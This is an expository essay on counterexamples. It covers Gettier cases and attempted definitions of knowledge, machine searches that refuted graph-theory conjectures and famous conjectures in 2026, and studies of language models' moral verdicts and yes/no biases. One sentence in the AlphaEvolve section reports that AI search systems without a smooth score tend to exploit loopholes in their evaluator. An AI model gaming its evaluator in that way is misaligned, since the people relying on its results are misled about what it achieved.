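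This theory handles Gettier's cases well, and it lasted nine years. Then Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described Henry, the man among the barn façades, and admitted that his own theory gets his case wrong. The barn causes Henry's belief in the ordinary way, yet Goldman thought that Henry doesn't know. (Goldman credited the case to Carl Ginet, according to the later paper *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*) People turned out to be divided about such cases, so Goldman may have given up the theory too quickly.

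In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed instead that knowledge is justified true belief without a defeater, leaving aside any basic knowledge that rests on no other belief. A defeater is a truth like the fact that Jones will not get the job, which would destroy Smith's justification if he learned it. Defining the term was difficult, and *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) sets out their successive attempts.

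Lehrer and Paxson first defined a defeater as a true statement that would leave the belief without complete justification if it were added to the person's evidence. In one counterexample, a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Tom's mother, a pathological liar whom the professor has never heard of, has said that the thief was Tom's twin brother. It is true that she said this, and the professor would have doubts on hearing it, but surely the professor knows that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson therefore added that the person must be justified in believing the defeater to be false. Smith meets this condition because he is justified in believing it false that Jones will lose the job, but the professor does not meet it because the professor has no opinion about Mrs Grabit.

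The three conditions still admit some statements that should not count as defeaters. Suppose the professor has good reason to believe, wrongly, that she comes from Miami. Then "I don't come from Miami, and Tom's mother blamed his brother" meets all three conditions, although Miami is irrelevant and Mrs Grabit is still a liar. A fourth condition rules this out by requiring that, if any consequence of the supposed defeater would undermine the belief by itself, the person is justified in thinking that consequence false too.

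In 1981 Robert Nozick defended the idea that knowledge tracks the truth, meaning that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. The travellers who saw a mirage fail this test because they would have believed there was water even without any. Saul Kripke replied with a version of the barn story in which all the real barns in Henry's district are red and all the façades are green. Henry passes the test for "that is a red barn", because he wouldn't think he was looking at a red barn if he weren't, but he fails it for "that is a barn", because he might have seen a green façade and taken it for a barn. Kripke's objection is better than the original barn story because it works whether or not people think Henry knows he is looking at a barn. It would be very odd if he knew that he was looking at a red barn but didn't know that he was looking at a barn.

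### Zagzebski's recipe

By the 1990s some philosophers suspected that the repairs were failing for a common reason. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, considers definitions on which knowledge is true belief plus some further condition, which we can call X. X might be justification, reliability or something more elaborate. If X is closely linked to truth but doesn't guarantee it, there is a recipe for a counterexample:

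1. Describe a belief that meets X as fully as knowledge requires, but is false through bad luck.
2. Add some good luck, unconnected with X, that makes the belief true.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposed that X is a matter of a person's faculties working properly in a suitable environment. So Zagzebski imagines Mary, who has good eyesight and has often recognised her husband in his usual chair from across a dim living room. One evening the man in the chair is her husband's brother, whom she believes to be in Australia. Mary wrongly believes that her husband is in the living room, though her eyes are working as well as ever and nobody is trying to fool her. Zagzebski then changes the case so that the husband is on the other side of the room, where Mary can't see him. Her belief is now true, and it is as well founded as before, but she doesn't seem to know that he is there.

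The recipe also works against weaker versions of the defeater theory. Dr Jones's patient has every symptom of virus X and a very high level of antibodies to it. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection because the patient's body chemistry is unusual. No false belief plays any part in the diagnosis, and no evidence that Dr Jones could obtain counts significantly against it. If the patient has also caught virus X, but so recently that it has had no effect yet, the diagnosis is true by luck.

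Zagzebski mentions several ways to escape the counterexamples. One can define justification so that no false belief is ever justified, which few philosophers accept. One can loosen the link between justification and truth so much that knowledge is mostly luck anyway, in which case Mary knows. Or one can add the absence of luck to the definition. Zagzebski didn't conclude that the search for a definition was pointless, and she offers her own in *What is Knowledge?*.

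The recipe needs a condition that a false belief can meet, but a false belief can't meet two of the conditions above. An eruption that never happened can't cause anyone to believe in it. And a person who holds a false belief would hold it if it were false, so the belief doesn't track the truth. The recipe therefore doesn't work against the causal and tracking theories, which is why critics needed barn cases to attack them. A Korean paper, *게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* (2015), argues that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases.

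### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose that a definition is wrong in 1% of cases and that testers pick cases at random. The definition has a 99% chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of passing 300 is about 5%. Passing 300 tests is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but a definition is supposed to have no errors. If it were wrong in one case in 10,000, it would have a 97% chance of passing 300 tests, and testers would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample.

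Nobody knows how to pick a *possible* case at random. Testers could sample from everyday life, but beliefs like Smith's are presumably rare there, so the definition of knowledge as justified true belief might pass thousands of such tests.

Philosophers do much better than this because they look for cases where a definition is likely to fail rather than choosing cases at random. It doesn't matter how rare the failures are. Someone who has Zagzebski's recipe can refute a vulnerable definition on the first attempt.

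The value of such a search depends on the searcher. As in the earlier calculation, *p* is the probability that the definition is correct beforehand. Let *s* be the chance that the searcher would find a counterexample if there were one. Assume that the searcher never accepts a bad counterexample. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the definition is correct is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*))

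If *p* is 10% and an excellent searcher (*s* = 90%) finds nothing, the probability rises to 53%. With a poor searcher (*s* = 20%), it rises only to 12%. A second excellent searcher who also finds nothing would raise the 53% to 92%, provided the two don't just think of the same stories.

People tend to overestimate *s*, the chance that a searcher finds a counterexample if one exists. It must have been low for the definition of knowledge as justified true belief before 1963, since Russell's stopped clock was in print and hardly anyone saw that it refuted the definition. One could estimate *s* by giving the searcher definitions with known errors and counting how many they find, but this would only test for errors that somebody had already thought of.

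### Faults that no case reveals

Even a perfect searcher, with *s* at 100%, would miss some faults. For example, "a person knows something if and only if they know it" has no counterexamples, but it is useless as a definition because it is circular.

Circularity is usually harder to spot. In 1968 Peter Unger proposed an account of knowledge as belief that is not true by accident, and the obvious way to repair the definition Gettier criticized is to add that the belief must not be true merely by luck. But a person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it is lucky to have the resulting true beliefs, and still knows what it says. So the definition has to specify which kind of luck prevents knowledge. If the only way to identify that kind is to ask whether the person knows, the definition is circular, and it will fit every verdict because people must already have reached the verdict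 to apply it.

Something similar can happen to the proposal that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have held the belief and been wrong. Juan Comesaña's counterexample is a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest correct directions, but she will move the party if she sees Michael. One guest nearly came dressed as Michael. If he had, Judy would have directed him to a house that the party was about to leave. Comesaña thinks that this guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have been wrong. A defender can reply that the possibility of the costume isn't close enough to count. That may be right, but unless the defender can explain what makes a possibility close without mentioning knowledge, they could give the same reply to any counterexample. Williamson accepts that one may have to decide whether someone knows in order to decide whether their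 belief is safe, which is no problem for him because he isn't offering a definition.

A definition can also match a concept in every possible case and still give the wrong account of it. Defining triangles with equal sides by their equal angles might be an example. Even if every animal with a heart has kidneys, we can easily imagine one that doesn't, which shows that having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. We can't separate being triangular (three-angled) from being trilateral (three-sided) this way, because nobody can imagine a triangle without three sides. Yet *Coextension and identity* points out that calling a figure triangular and calling it trilateral seem to be two different assertions.

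Fine (1992) argues in *Essence and Modality* that such differences are real. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, he belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates. But explaining what Socrates is doesn't require mentioning sets. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) suggests that 2 is by definition the number after 1, but not by definition 10 − 8.

Fine also describes two philosophers who agree about everything that is possible or necessary for people, minds and bodies. One thinks the person is basic, and the mind and body are abstractions from it. The other thinks the body is basic, and the person and mind are abstractions from it. Since they agree on what is possible, neither can refute the other with a counterexample.

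In *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, Williamson doubts that there is anything here to disagree about. He observes that people tend to say that being 8 is essential to the number 8 and that being 9 − 1 is not. But 9 − 1 *is* 8, so he concludes that they are making a mistake, and he blames a rule of thumb that could equally have misled Fine about Socrates. He accepts that "8" and "9 − 1" differ in structure. That difference is enough to make one definition more informative than another, even if both pick out the same thing. A child learning to count gets more from "the number after 7" than from "the number before 9".

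Someone can also avoid counterexamples by adding a long list of exceptions to a definition. They could define knowledge as justified true belief, except in the coins case, the Ford case, the mirage case and so on, and add each new counterexample to the list. Weatherson says that a theory that only lists our verdicts is no theory at all, and such a definition is an extreme case of overfitting.

### Concepts that may have no definition

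Perhaps the search for a definition of knowledge failed because there isn't one. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) made this idea famous with the example of games. Board games, card games and ball games have a lot in common, but when we look for a feature they all share, we keep finding exceptions. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall can't win. Chess takes skill, and some dice games take none. Wittgenstein compared this to a family in which some members share a nose and others a way of walking, but no feature belongs to everyone.

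Bernard Suits answered with a definition in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he argued that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could easily carry it there, but accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. The definition covers chess and the hundred metres. It also covers the joyless poker professional, since someone who plays for money can still accept the rules in order to make playing poker possible.

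Ring-a-ring o' roses is a harder case, because the children don't seem to be overcoming anything. A defender of Suits can say it is really a dance, though that sounds like the pupil's claim that the hollow cube wasn't a polyhedron. Suits probably defined an important kind of game rather than everything people call a game. But he did far better than Wittgenstein's readers expected, and his success shows how little we can conclude from a failure to find a definition. Someone who says a concept has no definition is relying on unsuccessful searches, just like someone who says a definition has no counterexamples.

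In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. People may therefore classify things by their similarity to typical examples, without using a definition. The ratings alone don't show this, because people also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, and "odd number" has an exact definition. Many of our general beliefs may also be like "ducks lay eggs", which is true even though no male duck does. If our beliefs about knowledge or games are like this, a strict definition of either will always have exceptions.

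Williamson thinks that knowledge is too basic to define. Not every concept can be defined in more basic terms, because the definitions would never end. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) he uses knowledge to explain other things, for example by identifying a person's evidence with what the person knows. He still accepts that knowledge requires truth and safety. His main argument is that epistemology goes better when it starts from knowledge. Failed attempts to repair the definition of knowledge could not have established that by themselves.

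### Improving a concept

A counterexample can refute a definition of knowledge whether or not a correct definition exists. *Conceptual Engineering*, an essay on an online forum, argues that testing definitions against counterexamples was legitimate only if concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions, and that they don't. But the assumption that a correct definition exists matters only to someone who hopes to eventually find a definition with no counterexamples.

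The essay makes a better point when it suggests improving concepts instead, which some philosophers call conceptual engineering. For example, people have long debated whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a forest with nobody there. The everyday word "sound" covers both a wave in the air and an experience, which almost always occur together. No example will show which of them sound really is, so having a separate word for each is more useful.

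Counterexamples play a smaller part when the aim is to change a concept. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto. The fact that everyone had called Pluto a planet did not refute their definition, because they meant to change that usage. A better objection was that the definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so it does not cover the thousands of planets around other stars. This kind of objection identifies a purpose that the new concept serves badly, so people can agree about it only if they agree on the purpose.

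Edward Craig's work on knowledge lies between the two approaches. In 1990 he argued that people need the concept of knowledge to identify reliable informants, and he gave an account of knowledge to fit that role. He accepted that his account conflicts with some common verdicts. Such an account risks changing the subject. A philosopher who has given "know" a new meaning does not answer someone who wonders whether they know that the sun will rise tomorrow.

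### What would support a definition

Handling new cases supports a definition more than handling the cases its author was trying to fit. The author could settle the wording first, and other people could then write cases without having seen it. This would also expose definitions that are just lists of exceptions, because they do badly on anything not yet on the list. To test for circularity, we can ask people to apply the conditions without using the concept being defined. If they can't decide whether a belief is lucky in the relevant way until someone tells them whether the believer knows, the condition doesn't help define knowledge.

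It also helps if the definition comes from an idea that has independent support. Ernest Sosa compares a believer to an archer. A skilful shot can hit the target without hitting it *because* it is skilful, for instance if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa defines knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's skill. Smith reasons competently, but the coins in his own pocket make his belief true by luck, as the second gust makes the arrow hit the target. Sosa didn't need a special clause for Gettier, because the same distinction applies to archery and anything else people try to do. The definition seems to imply that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and Sosa accepts that he does. This is less of a problem for the definition than it once seemed, given how ordinary people answer such questions.

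The best-supported definition of this kind may come from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proposed that a person following fixed rules, with enough time and paper, can calculate a function of whole numbers exactly when a certain simple machine can. He argued for it by considering what a clerk with a pencil does, such as reading a few symbols at a time and changing one of them. Alonzo Church had just proposed a definition that looked very different, and Turing proved the two were equivalent. Nobody has found a counterexample in the ninety years since, but mathematicians had good reasons to accept the definition before anyone had spent long looking for one.

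## Searching for counterexamples in mathematics by machine

A computer can search for counterexamples to a mathematical conjecture by generating candidates and checking each one, without relying on anyone's judgment. Much of this work has been in graph theory. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines called edges between some of them, and it is connected if you can get from any vertex to any other along the edges. Many conjectures about graphs claim that some quantity never falls below a certain bound, so a single graph below the bound refutes them. Trying every graph isn't practical, because there are over a billion connected graphs with 11 vertices alone, according to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023).

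### Wagner's method

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, refuted several published conjectures by training a neural network to build graphs. The network starts with no knowledge of the problem. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The network takes the possible edges one at a time and gives a probability for including each. A graph with 19 vertices has 171 possible edges. The program includes or omits each edge at random according to these probabilities, so it can build many different graphs.
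2. Once a graph is complete, a separate program computes its score. The network receives no other information.
3. The program keeps the graphs with the best scores and discards the rest.
4. It adjusts the network so that the choices behind the best graphs become more likely, and the next round begins.

To attack a different conjecture about graphs, one mainly has to change the scoring program.

One of the conjectures came from AutoGraphiX, a program that proposes relations between properties of graphs. It claims that every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 vertices satisfies:

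λ₁ + μ ≥ √(*n* − 1) + 1

Here μ is the matching number, the largest number of edges you can choose without any two sharing a vertex, and λ₁ is the graph's largest eigenvalue. A number λ is an eigenvalue of the graph if you can label the vertices with numbers, not all zero, so that the labels of each vertex's neighbours add up to λ times its own label.

Wagner ran the method on graphs with 19 vertices and rewarded low values of λ₁ + μ. After about 5,000 rounds, which typically take a few hours on an ordinary computer, it found a graph for which this sum was below the bound. The graph has two hubs, each with eight leaves of its own, and one more vertex connected to both hubs.

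Anyone can check this counterexample by hand. Every edge touches one of the two hubs, so you can't choose more than two edges without reusing a vertex, and μ = 2. We can find λ₁ by writing 1 on each leaf, √10 on each hub and 2 on the middle vertex, then replacing each number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Each leaf becomes √10, each hub becomes 8 + 2 = 10, and the middle vertex becomes 2√10. This multiplies every number by √10, and because the original numbers are all positive, √10 is the largest eigenvalue by a standard theorem. So λ₁ + μ is √10 + 2, or about 5.16, while the conjecture requires at least √18 + 1, or about 5.24.

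The score also ranks the graphs that fail. A graph's margin is the amount by which it violates the conjecture, which here is the bound minus (λ₁ + μ). A graph with a positive margin is a counterexample.

| Graph with 19 vertices | λ₁ | μ | λ₁ + μ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the vertices in a line | 1.98 | 9 | 10.98 | −5.73 |
| Two hubs next to each other, with 8 and 9 leaves | 3.46 | 2 | 5.46 | −0.22 |
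| A star (one hub with 18 leaves) | 4.24 | 1 | 5.24 | 0 |
| Wagner's graph | 3.16 | 2 | 5.16 | +0.08 |

A program that checked only whether each graph was a counterexample could not rank the second graph above the first. Even a good score can mislead, however. The star only just satisfies the conjecture, but adding any edge worsens its score and removing any edge disconnects it, so a program that improved one graph an edge at a time would get stuck there. Comparing many graphs in each round makes getting stuck less likely.

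The conjecture fails at 18 vertices, although Wagner found no counterexample smaller than his own and reported that the conjecture appears to be true up to 18. Deleting one leaf from Wagner's graph leaves μ at 2 and lowers λ₁ to √(8.5 + √1.25), or about 3.101. The total is 5.101, which is below the bound of 5.123 for 18 vertices. An unsuccessful search can miss a counterexample that differs by one leaf from a known one.

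Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture with a graph of 600 vertices. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* reports that later search methods refuted it within seconds.

Near misses can help people as well as programs. Another conjecture was that a certain quantity is always positive. After a few days, Wagner's network had only brought it down to about 0.4, for a graph with 30 vertices. But the best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle. Wagner tried larger graphs of roughly that shape and found a counterexample with 203 vertices.

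The method did badly when there was no good way to score a near miss. One question required two graphs with exactly the same list of eigenvalues (of a certain matrix), only one of which was regular in a particular way. None of the scores Wagner tried worked well, and the runs that succeeded seemed to do so by chance.

### Searching over programs

Newer systems use language models to write programs that search for counterexamples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of such programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, an evaluator runs each new version and scores its output, and the best versions go into the next round.

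*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most experiments, each program AlphaEvolve generated had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to a language model could lead to millions of quick checks. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and beat it on several. It worked best when the score was smooth, so that small improvements led towards a solution, and sometimes did poorly otherwise.

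Designing a smooth score can take ingenuity. The claim that any five people must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers has a counterexample. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only the two people beside them, no three all know one another and no three are all strangers. With larger groups, such arrangements are very hard to find, and most attempts contain some forbidden set of people. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026), AlphaEvolve's score included a bonus for a larger arrangement that still contained forbidden sets, and the bonus grew as the number of forbidden sets fell.

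People still have to decide which cases to test, what counts as a valid answer and how to score it. Without a smooth score, this kind of search tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the evaluator, according to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026).

### AutoGraphForge

*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) presents a system that proposes its own conjectures and then searches for counterexamples to them. The system starts with a table of a few hundred graphs and finds inequalities that hold for all of them. It tests each inequality on 348,207 stored graphs, then on randomly generated ones, and finally with search algorithms that include Wagner's. Any counterexample is added to the table, so the next round's conjectures have to fit it. The loop ends when a round produces no new counterexamples.

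Philosophers repair definitions in much the same way, and both they and the system can overfit. Pastorek warns of "monster conjectures" that fit every graph in the table by adding more and more terms, such as α ≤ 0.31Δ + 0.42ν − 0.07*m* + 1.8, where the letters stand for properties of the graph. Williamson finds the same problem in definitions of knowledge.

Pastorek divided the work among five runs that didn't share their counterexamples, and 8,281 conjectures survived. Pooling the counterexamples refuted 1,413 of these, and removing 346 duplicates left 6,522. For each of the 1,413, one run had already found a graph that refuted it, but that run was working on other conjectures. Somewhat similarly, Russell had published his stopped clock example before 1963, but philosophers had not yet used it against the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief.

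In an early test on 3,959 conjectures, stored and random graphs refuted 1,243, and the search algorithms refuted only six more. Pastorek hadn't tuned the algorithms, so they may be capable of more. Still, a good collection of awkward cases seems to be enough to refute many conjectures, and philosophers already have such a collection for the concept of knowledge.

Nobody knows how many of the 6,522 survivors are true. Pastorek inspected 100 of them, found that 49 were known results, and also proved two new ones by hand with short arguments. The last part of the system translates survivors into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program can check step by step, and has AI models try to prove them. Pastorek has so far tested this part only on trivial statements, such as the statement that the smallest number of edges at any vertex is no greater than the largest.

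### Famous conjectures refuted in 2026

Wagner worked on lesser-known problems, but in 2026 AI models refuted some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

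On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted a counterexample that came from work with the model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints it in full. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

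The determinant is −2 everywhere. Cook calls confirming this "a tedious but simple calculus exercise" in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. The rest is arithmetic, which shows that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the third coordinate of the second point becomes 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different points.

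The history of the Jacobian conjecture illustrates the asymmetry between proving and refuting. Monash Lens's *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* reports that many mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had announced proofs, and that others had found subtle errors in each one. The counterexample took about a day to confirm. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle on 20 July, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and Lean checks appeared the same day.

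Mathematicians can confirm a counterexample without understanding why it works. Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985 and couldn't tell how Alpöge had found the counterexample. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he shows how someone could have found one with elementary mathematics. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that an explanation in terms of the tangent lines of a curve came within four days. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

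The news that the Jacobian conjecture was false also helped to refute the related Gaussian Moments Conjecture. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was told this news in its prompt and asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture might exist. It produced a four-variable counterexample without further help. Given that example, Claude Fable 5 then found a three-variable one.

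For some conjectures, no single object can be a counterexample. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges you ever need to follow to get from one corner to another. Hirsch conjectured that the diameter is never more than *n* − *d*, where *n* is the number of facets and *d* is the dimension. A cube's diameter equals this limit, since 6 − 3 = 3 and opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 43 dimensions, and there is now one in 19, according to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*. But the known counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's limit only slightly, so mathematicians turned to the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows the diameter to be as large as some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*.

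One polytope can't refute this version, because a larger polynomial would still bound its diameter. A refutation requires an infinite family of polytopes and a proof that their diameters outgrow every polynomial. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released such a refutation, produced by an AI model. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls trying to answer the same question in 2010 with a group of mathematicians collaborating online.

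Huiberts, who works on optimization, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Nobody will ever check a polytope that large by counting edges. Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because Lean had checked it. That is reasonable, though someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture.

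In May, OpenAI had refuted another conjecture with an infinite family of counterexamples. That conjecture, by Paul Erdős, concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A group of outside mathematicians checked that proof. In October, the company announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Independent researchers were then examining the result, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

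### Tests of the skill itself

Finding a flaw in an answer can be harder than answering correctly. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, gave language models 324 faulty programs from programming contests and asked for an input that would make each one fail. A script checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules, then compared the faulty program's output with a correct program's.

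The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Seeing a correct solution barely helped. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because Sinha and colleagues removed programs that random inputs could break and favoured ones that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them. The results are nearly two years old, and the models that refuted the conjectures above are far stronger.

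*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested whether language models can produce countermodels, a task closer to what philosophers do. A countermodel is a situation in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. For example, the argument "All cats are furry, and Tom is furry, so Tom is a cat" has a countermodel with two objects, 0 and 1. Both are furry, only 0 is a cat, and "Tom" is the name of 1. A program called Z3 checked each countermodel that the language models gave.

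GPT-4o correctly judged which conclusions followed in 87% of problems but built a correct countermodel in only 10%. Across all the models, most of the incorrect answers were well-formed descriptions that didn't refute the argument, typically because they made one of the premises false. Gettier's case would fail in a similar way if Smith weren't justified. Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 89% on countermodels. In the final version of the study, from October 2026, Rabern and colleagues report that recent reasoning models do well on all the skills they tested.

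They also trained a small model on 100,000 countermodel problems. Its score on countermodels rose by about 16 points, but its score on judging which conclusions follow fell by about 6. This was one brief experiment on a model much weaker than current ones, but it is a reason to check whether training in refutation improves anything else.

### What mathematics supplies that philosophy lacks

All of these searches start from exact definitions. A program can compute the matching number of any graph, and nobody disputes the result. Mathematicians once disagreed about what counts as a polyhedron, as the quarrel in Lakatos's classroom shows, but the word "polytope" had a fixed meaning before anyone used a computer to study polytopes. The word "justified" still has no fixed meaning. Before a program could check whether Smith is justified, someone would have to define justification exactly, and epistemologists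 disagree about that almost as much as they do about knowledge.

A mathematical checker computes the same λ₁ + μ for a graph however confidently a model presents it. This also makes formal verifiers attractive for self-play. The checker can contain mistakes, and Pastorek notes that when a program "discovers" a counterexample to a well-established conjecture, the cause is almost always an error in the code. But once a programmer fixes the error, it is fixed for every later case. People who judge thought experiments are easier to influence, since even switching between two reasonable questions can reverse the majority verdict.

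Mathematicians can usually also measure how close a failed attempt came. The Jacobian conjecture is an exception, with no obvious measure, because a map's determinant either is constant or isn't. For thought experiments, the nearest equivalent may be the share of people who deny that the character knows. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, when there were fakes nearby, that share was 40% for Darrel's animal, 50% for Gerald's building and 82% for Emma's diamond. By this measure Emma's story is by far the best counterexample. But most people also denied that Emma knew when the story mentioned no fakes, so a search guided by this score could favor stories about diamonds whether or not they involved fakes.

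## Language models' verdicts on thought experiments compared with people's

Training a model on counterexamples could require verdicts on millions of cases, far more than people could read. A language model could supply the verdicts, but we would first want to know whether it judges cases as people do. The best-documented comparisons use moral dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would judge whether Smith has knowledge in Gettier's cases.

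### Early comparisons

One early test included a story by Joshua Knobe. A company chairman approves a new programme because it will make money. He knows it will also harm the environment, and he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, and he still doesn't care, most people say he didn't help it intentionally. These answers count against any definition of intentional action that ignores whether the results are good or bad.

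Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 Knobe's story and 13 other studies that a large project had already repeated with people. The model reproduced three of the eight results that they could analyse. They couldn't analyse the other six, which included Knobe's story and a trolley case, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, as if each question had one correct answer.

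A model that always gives the majority's answer doesn't show how people's answers vary. It would answer that Darrel knows which animal he is looking at whether or not there are lookalikes nearby, and so miss both the effect of lookalikes that Hall and colleagues found and the large minority who disagreed. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) gives the same warning about using models to repeat experiments.

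Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4 came closest to people, but agreement varied from study to study. Even when a model's answers correlated strongly with people's, the effects tended to be larger in the model's answers, partly because those answers varied less. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found similarly that in dilemmas about self-driving cars, models mostly shared people's preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but some were more uncompromising than people. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' preferences in such dilemmas also depend on the language of the prompt. The models tested in all three papers are now well out of date.

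### A preference for doing nothing

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more often than people did. A second experiment, with 490 people, confirmed this and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question changed which action "no" stood for. People didn't show this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

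You need two questions to distinguish a preference for inaction from an opinion about what should happen. Suppose you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering badly. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for you to decide, and you are asked whether you will tell them to do it. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

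Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) presented 218 such pairs to eight models in *OMIT the Action*. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely said "no" twice, but it said "yes" twice, which is also inconsistent, on almost a quarter of the pairs. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, said "no" twice on between 6% and 25% of pairs. These rates are higher than they would be for dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues picked pairs on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason as a utilitarian, a Kantian and so on. The bias was much less common in the pairs they left out. They tested no people,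 so only Cheung and colleagues' results show that models are worse than people in this respect.

When Lee and colleagues asked models to state a general moral principle before answering, the models were less likely to say "no" twice, although part of the drop came from models saying "yes" twice instead. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it made the bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered may rationalise its answer, which is a reason to ask a judge for its reasoning before its verdict.

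### Yes, no and the place on the page

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, using over a million questions. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. A model with a settled opinion should answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. Huang also swapped the order of the two options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

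On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning turned off. A tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a tendency to choose the last option accounted for −0.21. Turning reasoning on removed most of the bias. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, but when the options were labeled A and B, it had a strong tendency (0.42) to agree with whatever the question proposed. The words "yes" and "no" had presumably offset this tendency in the ordinary questions.

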